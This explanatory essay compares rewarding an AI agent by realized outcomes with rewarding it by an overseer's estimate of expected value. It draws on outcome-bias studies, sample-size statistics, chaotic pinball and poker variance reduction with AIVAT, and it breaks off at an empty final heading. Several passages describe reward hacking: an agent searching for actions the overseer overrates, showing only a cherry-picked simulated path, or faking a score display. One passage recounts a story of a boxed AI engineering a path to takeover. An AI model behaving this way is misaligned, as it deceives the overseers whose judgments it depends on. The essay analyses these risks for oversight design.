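# Judging an Action's Expected Value versus Predicting Its Realized Outcome

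## Expected value, realized outcome and two ways to reward an agent

Expected value and realized outcome are two standards for judging an action under uncertainty. The realized outcome is what happened after the action, out of everything that could have happened. The expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Decision theorists have long distinguished the two. The distinction now also matters in training AI, because a developer can reward an agent for how its action turned out or for how good someone expects the action to be.

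Suppose an AI agent advises a company to launch a product. The launch costs $2 million and has a 70% chance of bringing in $5 million and a 30% chance of bringing in nothing, so the company will either gain $3 million or lose $2 million. The expected value is 0.7 × $3 million − 0.3 × $2 million = $1.5 million. The company launches the product, but a storm shuts the port that week and the company loses its $2 million. The advice was bad by its realized outcome but good by its expected value, and it would be good advice again next year if the odds stayed the same.

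Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards as writing that "a decision is therefore a bet." Their experiments found that people have trouble judging a decision separately from its outcome. They told twenty students about a physician who goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve the patient's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of the people who have it. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the odds were the same in both versions. Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. The effect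 persisted even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

Outcomes do have legitimate uses. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew, when the judge has no better way to find out. An agent can also learn the odds from the results of many similar decisions, though never from one decision alone. Much of machine learning relies on learning from repeated results in this way.

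### The two rewards and a model of each

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward for each action and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. Outcome-based reward depends on what happened after the agent acted, such as the profit from the launch. Approval-based reward comes from an overseer, the person, group or model that judges the agent's actions, and the overseer must judge without seeing the consequences. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which describes an AI training method that rewards expected usefulness, requires that last condition. The bypass experiment supplies one reason for it, which is that a judge who knows the outcome lets luck affect the score.

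A simple model shows what each reward measures. Write Q(a) for the expected value of action a. An observed outcome is then

R = Q(a) + e

where e is luck. Over many repetitions e averages zero, which requires no faith that the world is fair: Q(a) is the average by definition, and e is whatever is left over. The standard deviation of e, written s, is the typical distance between a result and the average, and its square is the variance. For the product launch, Q is 1.5, and e is either +1.5 (with probability 0.7) or −3.5 (with probability 0.3), which makes s about 2.3, in millions of dollars. Some of that luck might yield to better market research. The rest is intrinsic unpredictability, uncertainty that no feasible measurement, model or intelligence could remove.

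A judgment has different errors:

J(a) = Q(a) + b(a) + n

Here n is random error, which averages zero and would change if the overseer judged again on another day or if another overseer from the same pool judged instead. The term b(a) is bias, a systematic gap between the average judgment and the true value. An overseer who on average puts the launch at $2.1 million has a bias of $0.6 million. The luck term e is absent because the overseer judges before anyone knows whether the storm will arrive.

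### Luck costs data

In the long run, an agent trained on realized outcomes learns to make good bets, just as one trained on approval does. Ordinary reinforcement learning, as Farquhar and colleagues define it, maximizes the expected sum of rewards, and the expected value of R is Q(a). A lucky result pushes the agent too far toward an action and an unlucky one too far away, but over enough trials these errors cancel.

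Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a version of this for REINFORCE, a classic algorithm that runs the agent several times and raises the probability of each action in proportion to the reward that followed. Adding random noise with an average of zero to every reward leaves the average update unchanged. The noise does add variance to the update, but the added variance is inversely proportional to the number of runs. They also consider a developer who can pay for more accurate rewards, but cannot reduce the noise below some floor and gains only modestly from each extra dollar. The best strategy in that case is to buy the cheapest rewards available and spend the savings on more runs. A developer who faces intrinsic unpredictability is in much the same position, and the remedy is again to run more trials.

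How many more? Suppose two actions have expected values that differ by d, and a developer tries each of them n times and compares the averages. Each average has variance s²/n, so the difference between them has variance 2s²/n and a standard error (the typical size of a purely accidental difference) of s√(2/n). A conventional test at the 5% significance level counts a difference as real when it exceeds about two standard errors. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true difference d has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above that line. So d must equal about 2.84 standard errors, and solving for n gives

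n ≈ 16 s² / d²

trials of each action. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, recommended that statisticians in the drug industry learn this formula by heart. If d = 1 and s = 10, it calls for about 1,600 trials of each action. Halving the difference quadruples the number. If the company wanted to tell its launch apart from a rival plan with the same spread of results but worth half a million dollars less, it would need 336 launches of each.

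An agent in training does not have to meet a drug regulator's standard of proof. If it picks the option with the higher average, and being right four times in five is good enough, it needs about 1.4 s²/d² trials, or roughly 140 where the stricter test requires 1,600. But the number of trials depends on s²/d² whatever the standard, and in some ordinary businesses that ratio is enormous.

Advertising is one of them. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 field experiments with large American retailers and financial firms. In a representative campaign, the advertiser spends 14 cents per person and has to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. Sales average $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75. Under Lehr's formula, an experiment then needs about 735,000 people in each group just to distinguish a very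 profitable campaign from one with no effect. Distinguishing a 15% return from a 5% loss takes hundreds of millions of person-weeks. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median experiment's confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide.

The same work shows why it matters that e averages zero *for each action*. Advertisers aim their ads at people who are likely to buy anyway. In one of Lewis and Rao's examples, the people who see an ad were already 10% more likely to buy, so a naive comparison of viewers with non-viewers finds a difference 600 times the size of the ad's real effect. More data does not remove this bias. The model R = Q(a) + e holds for randomized trials, and for agents that choose their own actions and get credit only for what those actions cause, but not for just any set of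 recorded outcomes.

Training on realized outcomes works when they are plentiful. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model to forecast world events and rewarded it according to what then happened, a signal they describe as very noisy and delayed. The model matched or beat the accuracy of o1, a leading model of the time, and its stated probabilities were much closer to the true frequencies. The training required a large supply of settled questions. *FutureWorld* (2026), which describes a related training system, puts the number at over 110,000 events from the prediction market Polymarket.

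### When the data cannot be bought

Two things make the need for so many trials a real limit. The first is delay. A developer whose outcomes take five years to arrive can run the 1,600 trials for a single comparison in parallel and wait only once. Training, however, requires a long series of comparisons, because the agent changes after each batch of rewards and its new behavior needs outcomes of its own. As a rough measure of the problem, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) notes that a task that ends in plain success or failure yields at most one bit of information, and that an agent on a long task may write more than a million tokens (fragments of words) before that bit arrives. The essay cites the writer Steve Newman's example of an agent learning to run month-long projects, which would learn slowly because it would get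 only one bit of feedback from each project. Partial credit along the way would help, but somebody has to decide how much credit each step deserves, and that is already a judgment about expected value.

The second is that some decisions happen once. A company can't repeat a merger with its largest rival 1,600 times. Suppose again that d = 1 and s = 10, and that luck follows a bell curve. Even if the company could try each option once and compare the results, the better option would have the better result only about 53% of the time, so the realized outcome is only slightly better than chance as feedback on that decision.

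### What a judge has to get right

Approval avoids the wait and the repetition, but it introduces the bias b(a), which extra data does not remove. Timor and colleagues also prove that when the reward has a systematic error, more runs reduce the random part of the update's error but leave the systematic part unchanged.

A biased judge can still be useful, because an agent that is choosing between actions needs only their order. Let action 1 be better than action 2 by d. The difference between the two judgments is

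J(1) − J(2) = d + [b(1) − b(2)] + random error

and the random error fades as the overseer repeats the judgment or more overseers join in. On average, then, the judge ranks the two actions correctly whenever the b terms differ by less than d. An error that both actions share cancels out. An overseer who overrates every launch by $10 million will still pick the better of two launches, and an overseer who is right about one and overrates the other by $0.6 million will pick the wrong one if the true gap is $0.5 million and the error favors the weaker plan.

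The same cancellation happens in actual training algorithms. In Timor and colleagues' result, the damage depends on how the average bias *changes* with the agent's behavior, so a constant error has no effect in a task of fixed length. Group-normalized methods, now common for language models, have the agent produce several answers to one question and score each relative to the group's average, as Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rate or Fate?*. Adding ten points to every answer therefore leaves the scores unchanged.

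Their main result also fits the rule. They study a checker that marks answers to programming problems as right or wrong and makes mistakes in both directions. If a good answer has a value of 1 and a bad answer 0, then d = 1. A checker that fails 20% of good answers and passes 10% of bad ones has a bias of −0.2 on good answers and +0.1 on bad ones. These biases differ by 0.3, which is less than d, so the ranking survives. It reverses when the two error rates add up to more than 1. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python, accuracy rose if the sum was below 1 and fell if it was above 1. In their analysis, errors below that threshold slow learning but don't change where it ends. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) concludes instead that wrong marks weaken the signal and the agent settles at a worse end point. Both could be right if a weak signal does lasting harm only when something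 counteracts it, such as a penalty for drifting from the original model. Rad and colleagues leave such penalties out of their basic equations.

For more than two actions, *Exploration via Exploitation* (2026) derives a guarantee that the agent picks the best action if twice the largest error in any estimate is smaller than the gap between the best action and the runner-up. The factor of two covers the worst case, in which the judge underrates the best action and overrates its rival by the same amount. When this condition isn't met, the loss is often small. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) observes that confusing two actions of nearly equal value loses almost nothing, and that errors do most of their harm when they are about as large as the gap. In the two-action case, the loss from a wrong ranking is d, and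 a ranking is wrong on average only if the biases differ by more than d, so the loss never exceeds the difference in bias.

The overseer's error cancels only if all the options share it, and doing nothing is usually one of the options. An overseer who overrates all launches probably does not overrate doing nothing, so the error will not cancel and the company will launch too often. An agent that searches through thousands of possible actions is also more likely than a casual adviser to find one that the overseer badly overrates. Reward hacking means earning high reward through behavior the designer would not want, and here it consists of finding actions with a large b.

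Ranking actions also takes a different kind of knowledge from forecasting results. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a college that wants fewer students to drop out. Midterm grades may predict well who will leave, but they are little help in deciding whether a given student needs calculus tutoring or money. A diagnostic test or a question about the student's job is more useful for that. In the paper's mathematical model, the best measurement for predicting an outcome is almost never the best one for improving it. The model assumes that the college already knows how each cause affects the outcome. In practice, an overseer would have to estimate those effects, and its bias would enter through the estimates.

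So the inability to predict how an action will turn out does not by itself prevent anyone from judging whether to take it. In fields where the result of a single act is unpredictable, whether overseers can judge well depends on whether their b terms are small enough that their errors differ between actions by less than the actions differ in value. This could easily vary with the field. In pandemics, for instance, rare extremes dominate the expected value, and an overseer who leaves one of them out may be wrong by more than any gap between policies. Pinball is much easier to judge, because the averages are easy to measure even though chaos makes the path of a single ball unpredictable.

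## Pinball, where single paths are unpredictable but averages are not

If a player could launch a pinball twice in exactly the same way, it would follow the same path twice. No player can, and on some parts of the table a difference too small to measure soon determines where the ball goes. Physicists call this kind of motion chaotic. It is deterministic, meaning each state of the system leads to only one future, but tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. The weather is also chaotic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), much of the confusion about determinism comes from equating it with predictability.

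### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how soon the ball becomes unpredictable as it bounces between three round disks near the top of the table. The disks are arranged in an equilateral triangle. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm. Heninger leaves out friction, the slope of the table and the bumpers that kick the ball, so the ball moves at a constant speed and changes direction only when it hits a disk. The goal is to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

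Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance δ apart. The disk is curved, so they hit it at points where the surface faces in slightly different directions. These directions differ by at least δ/R (in radians). A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so turning the surface by some angle turns the outgoing path by twice as much, and the two paths now diverge at an angle of at least 2δ/R. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

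(2L/R) × δ

With Heninger's numbers, 2L/R = 5, so each bounce multiplies the distance between the balls by at least 5. After N bounces, they are at least 5ᴺ × δ apart.

An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ m wide. If δ starts at that size, it reaches 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or about 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. This is more than a disk's radius, so one ball could hit a disk in the center while the other missed it. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the path beyond 12 bounces. The true limit is probably lower, because 5 is the smallest possible factor and the calculation ignores the errors in direction that build up between bounces.

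The rate at which small errors grow is called the Lyapunov exponent, written λ. An error that starts at δ grows to about δ × e^(λt) after time t. ChaosBook's *Geometry of chaos*, the opening part of an online graduate textbook, uses λ to work out how far ahead anyone can predict. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size D, the prediction horizon is

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(D/δ)

If time is measured in bounces, λ is at least ln 5, or about 1.6. Better measurement helps little because the starting error δ appears only inside a logarithm. Measuring ten times more precisely adds about 1.4 bounces. Predicting 24 bounces instead of 12 would require a starting error 244 million times smaller than an atom, which is thousands of times smaller than a proton.

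Heninger bases the atom-sized limit on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which the ball's velocity becomes less certain as its position is fixed more precisely. That limit is too strict for a steel ball weighing about 80 grams. At ordinary pinball speeds, the uncertainty principle alone would allow errors as small as roughly 10⁻¹⁷ m, although no real launch could come close to that because the ball and the disks are made of vibrating atoms. The correction makes little difference to the argument, since ten million times more precision increases the number of predictable bounces only from 12 to about 22.

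### Counting the survivors

For three disks, ChaosBook instead asks what fraction of a large number of randomly launched balls will still be in play after n bounces.

The disks on its table have a radius of 1 and centers 6 apart, so the gap between them is 4 times the radius, compared with 2.5 times on Heninger's table. Heninger's formula then gives a factor of at least 8 per bounce. If the radius is 1 cm, an atom-sized error outgrows the disk on the ninth bounce, so single paths are even harder to predict on this table.

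A ball leaving disk 1 can be described by two numbers, its position on the disk's edge and its direction, so each possible departure is a point on a chart with two axes. The departures that lead to another disk form two strips on this chart, one for disk 2 and one for disk 3, and all the other balls escape. Within each strip, the balls that go on to hit another disk form two thinner strips. There are therefore four strips of balls that survive two bounces, eight for three bounces, and 2ⁿ for n bounces. The strips' share of the chart's area is the fraction of balls still in play.

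The number of strips doubles with each bounce, but the strips get thinner much faster than that. If a path magnifies errors tenfold at each bounce, a ball needs ten times better aim to survive one more, so the strip around that path becomes ten times thinner. Each strip contains a path that would repeat itself forever, and ChaosBook estimates the strip's width from the magnification along that path. The two simplest repeating paths run back and forth between two disks and around all three in a triangle. At this spacing they magnify errors by factors of about 9.9 and 11.8 per bounce. The share of balls that survive each further bounce is then roughly

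1/9.9 + 1/11.8 ≈ 0.19

About 19 balls in every 100 survive the next bounce, then 19% of those survive the one after, and so on. Measured in time rather than bounces, the fraction still in play falls as e^(−γt), where γ is the escape rate. For a ball with a speed of 1, γ is 0.41033840..., so about a third of the remaining balls leave in the time it takes a ball to travel one disk radius. *Periodic Orbit Theory* gives the average time a ball stays trapped as 1/γ, or about the time it takes to travel 2.4 disk radii.

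The calculation converges quickly. According to ChaosBook's *Cycle expansions*, the two simplest paths give an escape rate of 0.39. Adding the next-longest repeating path gives 0.4105, and one more step gives 0.410338. By the tenth step the answer has 31 decimal places. Long paths add little because they nearly retrace a series of short ones.

This calculation uses the magnification of errors that makes a single ball's path unpredictable. *Wave packet autocorrelation functions for quantum hard-disk and hard-sphere billiards* gives the general rule that the escape rate equals the rate at which errors grow minus the rate at which the number of possible routes grows. On ChaosBook's table, errors grow at a rate of about 2.37 per bounce and the number of routes at 0.69, so the escape rate is 1.68 per bounce. The fraction of balls that remain after each bounce is therefore e^(−1.68), or about 0.19,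 which agrees with the estimate from the strips.

Averages like these can guide a decision. Suppose a designer wants as many bounces as possible and can place the centers of the disks either 3 or 6 radii apart. The same two-path estimate gives a survival rate of about 48% per bounce on the close table and 19% on the wide one. A ball in play will make an average of about 0.9 further bounces on the close table and 0.2 on the wide one. The close table is the better choice, though nobody can say which table will do better with the next ball. The designer could also learn which table is better on average by experiment, and by Lehr's formula about 35 balls on each would be enough.

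The designer has to know which outcome matters. If the aim were to keep the ball between the disks for the most seconds, the wide table would be better. Its escape rate is 0.410, compared with 0.678 for the close table, because a ball on the close table gets its next chance to escape much sooner.

### The single-future error

An overseer who understands the physics perfectly can still misjudge a shot by imagining only one future. Suppose an AI agent proposes a launch and supports it with a simulation in which the ball ends up in a pocket worth 100 points. The simulation is correct for a ball launched exactly as specified. But the real launcher always misses the specified launch by a little, and only one in ten of the nearby launches reaches the pocket. If the others score nothing, the expected value is

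0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10

An overseer who relies on the simulated path overrates the shot by 90 points. If the alternative is a safe shot worth 30 points, the overseer will choose the first shot even though the safe one is better by 20.

The overseer should run the simulation many times, from starting points that vary as much as the real launcher does, and average the scores. Tracing a single path to more decimal places does not help, because in a chaotic system, as ChaosBook puts it, "only a ball of nearby initial points makes physical sense." The standard deviation of the scores in this example is 30 points, so the average of 100 runs would have a standard error of 3 points, easily precise enough to tell a shot worth 10 points from one worth 30.

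If the overseer simulates one nearby launch picked at random, it will score 100 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, so the estimate is very noisy but correct on average. The estimate becomes biased when somebody chooses the path because of how it ends. An agent that searches through thousands of simulated launches will almost always find one that scores 100, and if it shows the overseer only that one, the overseer will overrate the shot every time. It is safer for the overseer to choose the starting points.

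### When two shots are worth the same

Sometimes the overseer judges correctly but has no reason to prefer either option. Suppose a player can aim at one point on a disk or at another a millimeter away, and the launcher scatters both shots slightly. After a few bounces, the possible paths of each shot have spread over the whole region between the disks.

Errors would also grow on a table with one or two disks, but the paths would separate and never meet again. With three disks, the paths keep separating and coming back together, which ChaosBook calls mixing. According to ChaosBook, mixing should make the eventual distribution of the surviving balls insensitive to smooth changes in how they started. Once the balls reach that distribution, the two shots have nearly the same prospects, so only the first few bounces can make one better than the other.

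Suppose a ball that survives three bounces goes on to score 40 points on average, whichever way the player aimed. If 30% of balls survive that long with one shot and 20% with the other, the shots are worth 12 and 8 points, and the whole difference comes from the early bounces. If 30% survive with either shot, both are worth 12 points, even if any two balls later follow very different paths.

In the earlier model's terms, d is now close to zero, so ranking the shots by their results would take an enormous number of trials and bring almost no benefit.

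This applies to small changes in the shot, but small changes to the table can have stranger effects. In one ChaosBook example, a particle bounces down a slanted washboard. Its average speed can be calculated, but a tiny change in the slope can shift that average by making the particle miss a ridge it used to graze. A slightly steeper board can therefore make the particle slower, and an overseer who assumed that steeper always means faster would sometimes rank two boards in the wrong order. In most real systems, impurities and outside disturbances smooth out these effects.

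ChaosBook also cautions that its methods work in practice only when a few variables capture the essential motion. For a very turbulent system, "we are out of luck," and the theory has had little practical success with the very noisy systems of biology and economics, where it is hard to tell chaos from noise. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from the research group that published Heninger's essay, adds that in some systems the distribution of outcomes, and with it the average, may itself change chaotically. An overseer in a field like economics can't derive the expected value from the laws of motion and has to estimate it from past cases, which may no longer apply because an economy, unlike a pinball table, changes over time.

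### Does chaos limit very capable AI?

Heninger meant the essay as an argument about superintelligence. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) defines a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. Even a superintelligence could not predict the ball's path beyond about 12 bounces. Heninger infers that it also could not plan a strategy that performs consistently well in a chaotic system, so chaos limits its skill.

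AI Impacts illustrates the idea with three games. Almost everyone learns to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a machine can't do better. Chess left plenty of room for improvement, and computers have been better than the best humans since 1997. In pinball, neither a human nor a machine can plan the next move if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns to the flippers, the small bats the player controls. To beat humans, an AI would have to react faster or keep the ball out of the most chaotic parts of the table.

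Heninger acknowledges that expert players already keep the ball out of those parts. They catch it on a flipper, then aim it carefully up a ramp that scores a lot of points and returns it to the flippers. Heninger finds this rather boring to watch, and guesses that designers made some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

Critics on the forum LessWrong took this as a refutation. In the discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, one commenter objects that the calculation can't show anything about skill because it has no player in it, and asks whether the conclusion would have been different if the answer had been 13 bounces or 1,200. The commenter also gives a counterexample in which one action leads into an environment that nobody can predict even one step ahead, while another earns the maximum reward. An agent will learn to take the reward every time without needing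 to know anything about the chaos it avoids. A later review quotes the writer Gwern as saying that professionals can go for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by fatigue.

A good plan generally avoids depending on things that nobody can predict. Where it can't avoid them, frequent corrections may replace a long forecast. The commenter's example is a fusion reactor, whose extremely chaotic plasma would dissipate within milliseconds if a fast control system did not keep adjusting it. The pinball calculation shows why this works. A machine that could measure and correct the ball's path after every bounce would need to predict only one bounce ahead. An error of 0.1 mm would grow to perhaps a millimeter over that bounce, and the machine could correct it before it grew further.

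Economists have studied the same trade-off. *Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2021) models a decision-maker who adapts to a changing environment, and finds that short-run predictions can partly replace long-run ones if the decision-maker can adjust along the way. *Valuing predictability*, an earlier working paper, finds that short-run predictability is often more important than long-run predictability, even when adjusting is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain. *The Forecast Trap* (2022) shows that the model that best predicts an ecological system may not be the best guide to managing it, as with the college's midterm grades.

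The critics are right about skill, but Heninger is right that chaos rules out some plans. AI Impacts describes a story people sometimes tell about advanced AI. An AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in a later conversation, and this starts a chain of events that ends with factories capable of killing everyone. No intelligence could foresee that chain from the beginning. But an AI that could watch events and intervene again would not need to, and AI Impacts accepts that intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems.

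Chaos also doesn't prevent cheating. The same LessWrong commenter lists nine ways to get a high score without playing well, such as moving the ball with magnets, opening the back of the machine to reach its operator mode, and gluing false numbers over the display. If a developer computed an agent's reward from a photograph of the display, the agent would get full reward for the false numbers. An overseer who judged the action itself could easily reject it if they knew about the glue.

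The possibility of later corrections also complicates the overseer's job in honest play. A shot up the ramp is worth much more if the agent will catch the returning ball than if it will miss. The shot's expected value is an average over the agent's future moves as well as over luck, so an overseer who rates one move has to estimate how well the agent will play the rest of the game.

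## Poker, where value estimates take the luck out of results

In the spring of 2015, four of the world's best poker players spent two weeks in a Pittsburgh casino playing against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. The game was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players each get two private cards, up to five shared cards are dealt in stages, and a player may bet up to their whole stack at every stage. Each professional played 20,000 hands. According to the university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), the humans finished $732,713 ahead in play money. This lead was not quite enough for statistical significance, and the university called the result a tie.

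Poker players measure results in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand, and the professionals won just over 9 big blinds per 100 hands. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017) write in *AIVAT* that professionals consider such a margin huge, yet it was only on the edge of statistical significance after 80,000 hands because results vary so much from hand to hand. In their simulated games, the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. If the Claudico match had a similar spread, the professionals' lead was almost exactly twice its standard error of about 4.6 big blinds per 100 hands.

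A designer can average out the luck in pinball by launching many balls, but it is harder to play enough poker hands against professionals to do the same. In poker, though, unlike most activities, anyone who sees the cards afterwards can work out how lucky each player was.

### One all-in hand

AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) keeps the realized outcome of each hand and uses estimates of expected value to remove some of the luck from it.

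Suppose an agent holds the ace of clubs and the king of diamonds, and its opponent holds the queens of spades and hearts. The shared cards so far are the king, seven and two of spades and the three of diamonds. Both players have put in their last 100 chips, so there are no more decisions to make, and one card is still to come. The agent's pair of kings is ahead. Of the 44 cards left, 11 would give the opponent the win (nine spades and the two other queens), and the other 33 would not. The agent's expected value is

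0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 100 = 50 chips

The last card is a spade and the agent loses 100 chips. AIVAT adds the expected value before the card, which was 50, and subtracts the value after it, which is −100. The corrected result is −100 + 50 − (−100) = 50. If the card had been harmless, the agent would have won 100 chips and the corrected result would have been 100 + 50 − 100 = 50, so the agent gets the same score whichever card comes.

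Here the value after the card is certain. Earlier in a hand it is only an estimate, because more cards and bets are to come. Write u(o) for the estimated value after card o, and ū for the average of these estimates over every card that could have come, weighted by the odds. The correction is ū − u(o), and its own average is

Σ p(o) × [ū − u(o)] = ū − ū = 0

where p(o) is the probability of card o. Nothing in that line requires the estimates to be any good. It requires only that p(o) is right and that the "expected value before the card" is the average of the same estimates, and not a separate guess. The table shows what happens to the all-in hand under estimates of different quality.

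| Estimated value after a harmless card / a losing card | Corrected result after a harmless card | Corrected result after a losing card | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 100 | −100 | 50 | 87 |
| 100 / −100 (exact) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 / −20 (vague) | 80 | −40 | 50 | 52 |
| −100 / 100 (backwards) | 150 | −250 | 50 | 173 |

The backwards estimates double the noise, but even they leave the average at 50.

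Statisticians call this kind of correction a control variate, meaning a quantity with a known average that rises and falls with the thing they want to measure. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) gives the standard result that an optimally weighted control variate leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance, where ρ is its correlation with the outcome. A control variate with a correlation of 0.95 therefore removes about 90% of the variance.

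In a full hand, AIVAT repeats the correction every time the dealer turns over cards and every time the agent makes a random choice. Good poker requires some randomness, and if the evaluator knows that the agent bluffs 30% of the time in a certain spot, AIVAT can treat the decision to bluff like a card with known odds. AIVAT also averages over the private cards the agent could have held, since an opponent who can't see them would have bet the same way whichever ones the agent held. It doesn't correct for the choices of an opponent whose strategy the evaluator doesn't know, so that part of the luck stays in the result.

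### How much luck the correction removes

Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands of no-limit hold'em in which a program played itself with a big blind of 2 chips. The method reduced the standard deviation per hand from 25.96 chips to 8.10. An earlier method, which corrected for the cards alone, reduced it only to 21.29. The value estimates were crude because they came from a drastically simplified version of the game that doesn't distinguish between most card situations.

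Consider an edge of 0.1 chip per hand. This is 5 big blinds per 100 hands, which Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, give as the typical win rate of a strong professional. For the edge to equal 1.96 standard errors, the raw results require

(1.96 × 25.96 / 0.1)² ≈ 259,000 hands

and the corrected results about 25,000. Anyone who wants an 80% chance of detecting the edge, as in Lehr's formula, needs roughly twice as many in both cases.

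Leduc hold'em, a toy game with one private card each and one shared card, is small enough for researchers to calculate an agent's true expected value. When a program played itself and the value estimates came from its own strategy, AIVAT cut the standard deviation from 3.5 chips to 0.006, so nearly every hand gave the same score. Burch and colleagues then brought in an opponent that called or raised at random, but kept the old estimates, which no longer fit. The agent's true expected value against this opponent was 0.694 chips per hand. AIVAT's average over 100,000 hands was 0.691, well within its margin of error, but the standard deviation fell only from 5.76 to 1.44. When AIVAT also corrected for the random opponent's choices, the standard deviation rose to 1.78, presumably because the estimates of what those choices were worth were inaccurate.

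The correction can change who appears to have won. In 2019 the program Pluribus played 10,000 hands of six-player hold'em against professionals. It lost an average of 7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 8.8. After the AIVAT correction, the best available estimate of its expected value was a gain of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5.

Researchers now use AIVAT to test language models. Provost and colleagues had 14 models play 5,000 hands each against a very strong poker program. The best of them, a version of GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, give or take 3. If the raw results had the same spread as in Burch and colleagues' games, the standard error of the best model's result would have been about 18, larger than its loss. Playing more hands to reduce that error was hardly an option, since the most expensive model's 5,000 hands cost $1,915.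 In *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), GPT-5.5 lost 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands with advice written by expert players, compared with 13.2 without it.

Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, measured a larger effect than Burch and colleagues had. Over 71,439 hands by 15 language-model agents, the correction reduced the variance by a median factor of 54, compared with about 10 in the earlier games. They wanted to let an evaluator stop as soon as the answer is clear. Estimating an agent's average result to within half a big blind per hand typically took 57 hands with corrected scores, while none of the raw scores reached that precision in 4,000 to 5,000 hands. These figures depend on an approximate guarantee, however, and in resampling tests the intervals for corrected scores missed the true average 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A stricter method has to allow for the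 largest possible result, however little the results have varied so far. With that method, raw scores needed only 1.37 times as many hands as corrected ones at a target of one big blind.

### Estimates chosen after the fact

The proof that the correction averages zero assumes that the evaluator fixed the estimates before the card came. Suppose the last card in the all-in hand was the queen of diamonds, and the evaluator then values that card at −440 chips and every other card at 0. The average over 44 cards is −10, so the correction is −10 + 440 = 430, and the agent's loss of 100 becomes a win of 330. The odds and arithmetic are correct, but the evaluator chose the estimates to suit the card.

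Kim and Sandholm did this systematically with the Pluribus hands. They first adjusted the value estimates to make the corrected results vary as little as possible, much as earlier researchers had proposed. Every player then appeared to have won more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. Next they tuned the estimates toward a chosen conclusion, and could show with overwhelming statistical significance that each of the 14 players had won, and also that each had lost.

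They advise fixing the value estimates before looking at the data. *AV-AIVAT* is slightly less strict and allows the estimates to improve during the match, using only earlier hands so that no hand affects its own correction.

Kim and Sandholm also found that they could legitimately reduce the noise further by giving less weight to hands with uncertain value estimates, which cut the number of hands needed by 43%. The weighted average can be biased if the uncertain hands also tend to be unusually good or bad, but the estimated bias in their data was small.

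### What pure approval gives up

The corrected result is R + ū − u(o), where R is the chips won or lost. The same sum in a different order is

ū + [R − u(o)]

The first term is the overseer's estimate of the bet's value before the card arrives, and pure approval uses only this term. The bracket compares the actual result with the result expected after the card, according to the overseer's estimates. On average, it equals the overseer's error with the sign reversed. In the table's vague example, ū is 40 although the bet is worth 50, so the overseer has a bias of −10. The bracket is 40 after a harmless card and −80 after a losing one, so its average is 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 80 = 10, which cancels the bias exactly.

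Pure approval, the kind of reward that MONA uses, drops the bracket, which removes the bracket's noise but keeps the bias. Which is better depends on how often the situation repeats. On a single hand, the approval score of 40 is off by 10 chips, while the corrected result is typically off by 52. Repetition shrinks only the noise, so the corrected results become more accurate than approval after about 27 hands, while raw results would need about 75. For a merger that happens once, approval would be better even with a fairly biased judge, as long as the bias is smaller than the effect of luck.

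The bracket also prevents an agent from raising its average corrected score by exploiting flaws in the value estimates, as Burch and colleagues point out. An agent trained on pure approval can exploit such flaws by searching for actions the overseer overrates. But the bracket protects only against errors in the estimates. If the agent can tamper with the chip count, as the pinball cheat did with the display, the false count enters R directly.

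### Odds that nobody has

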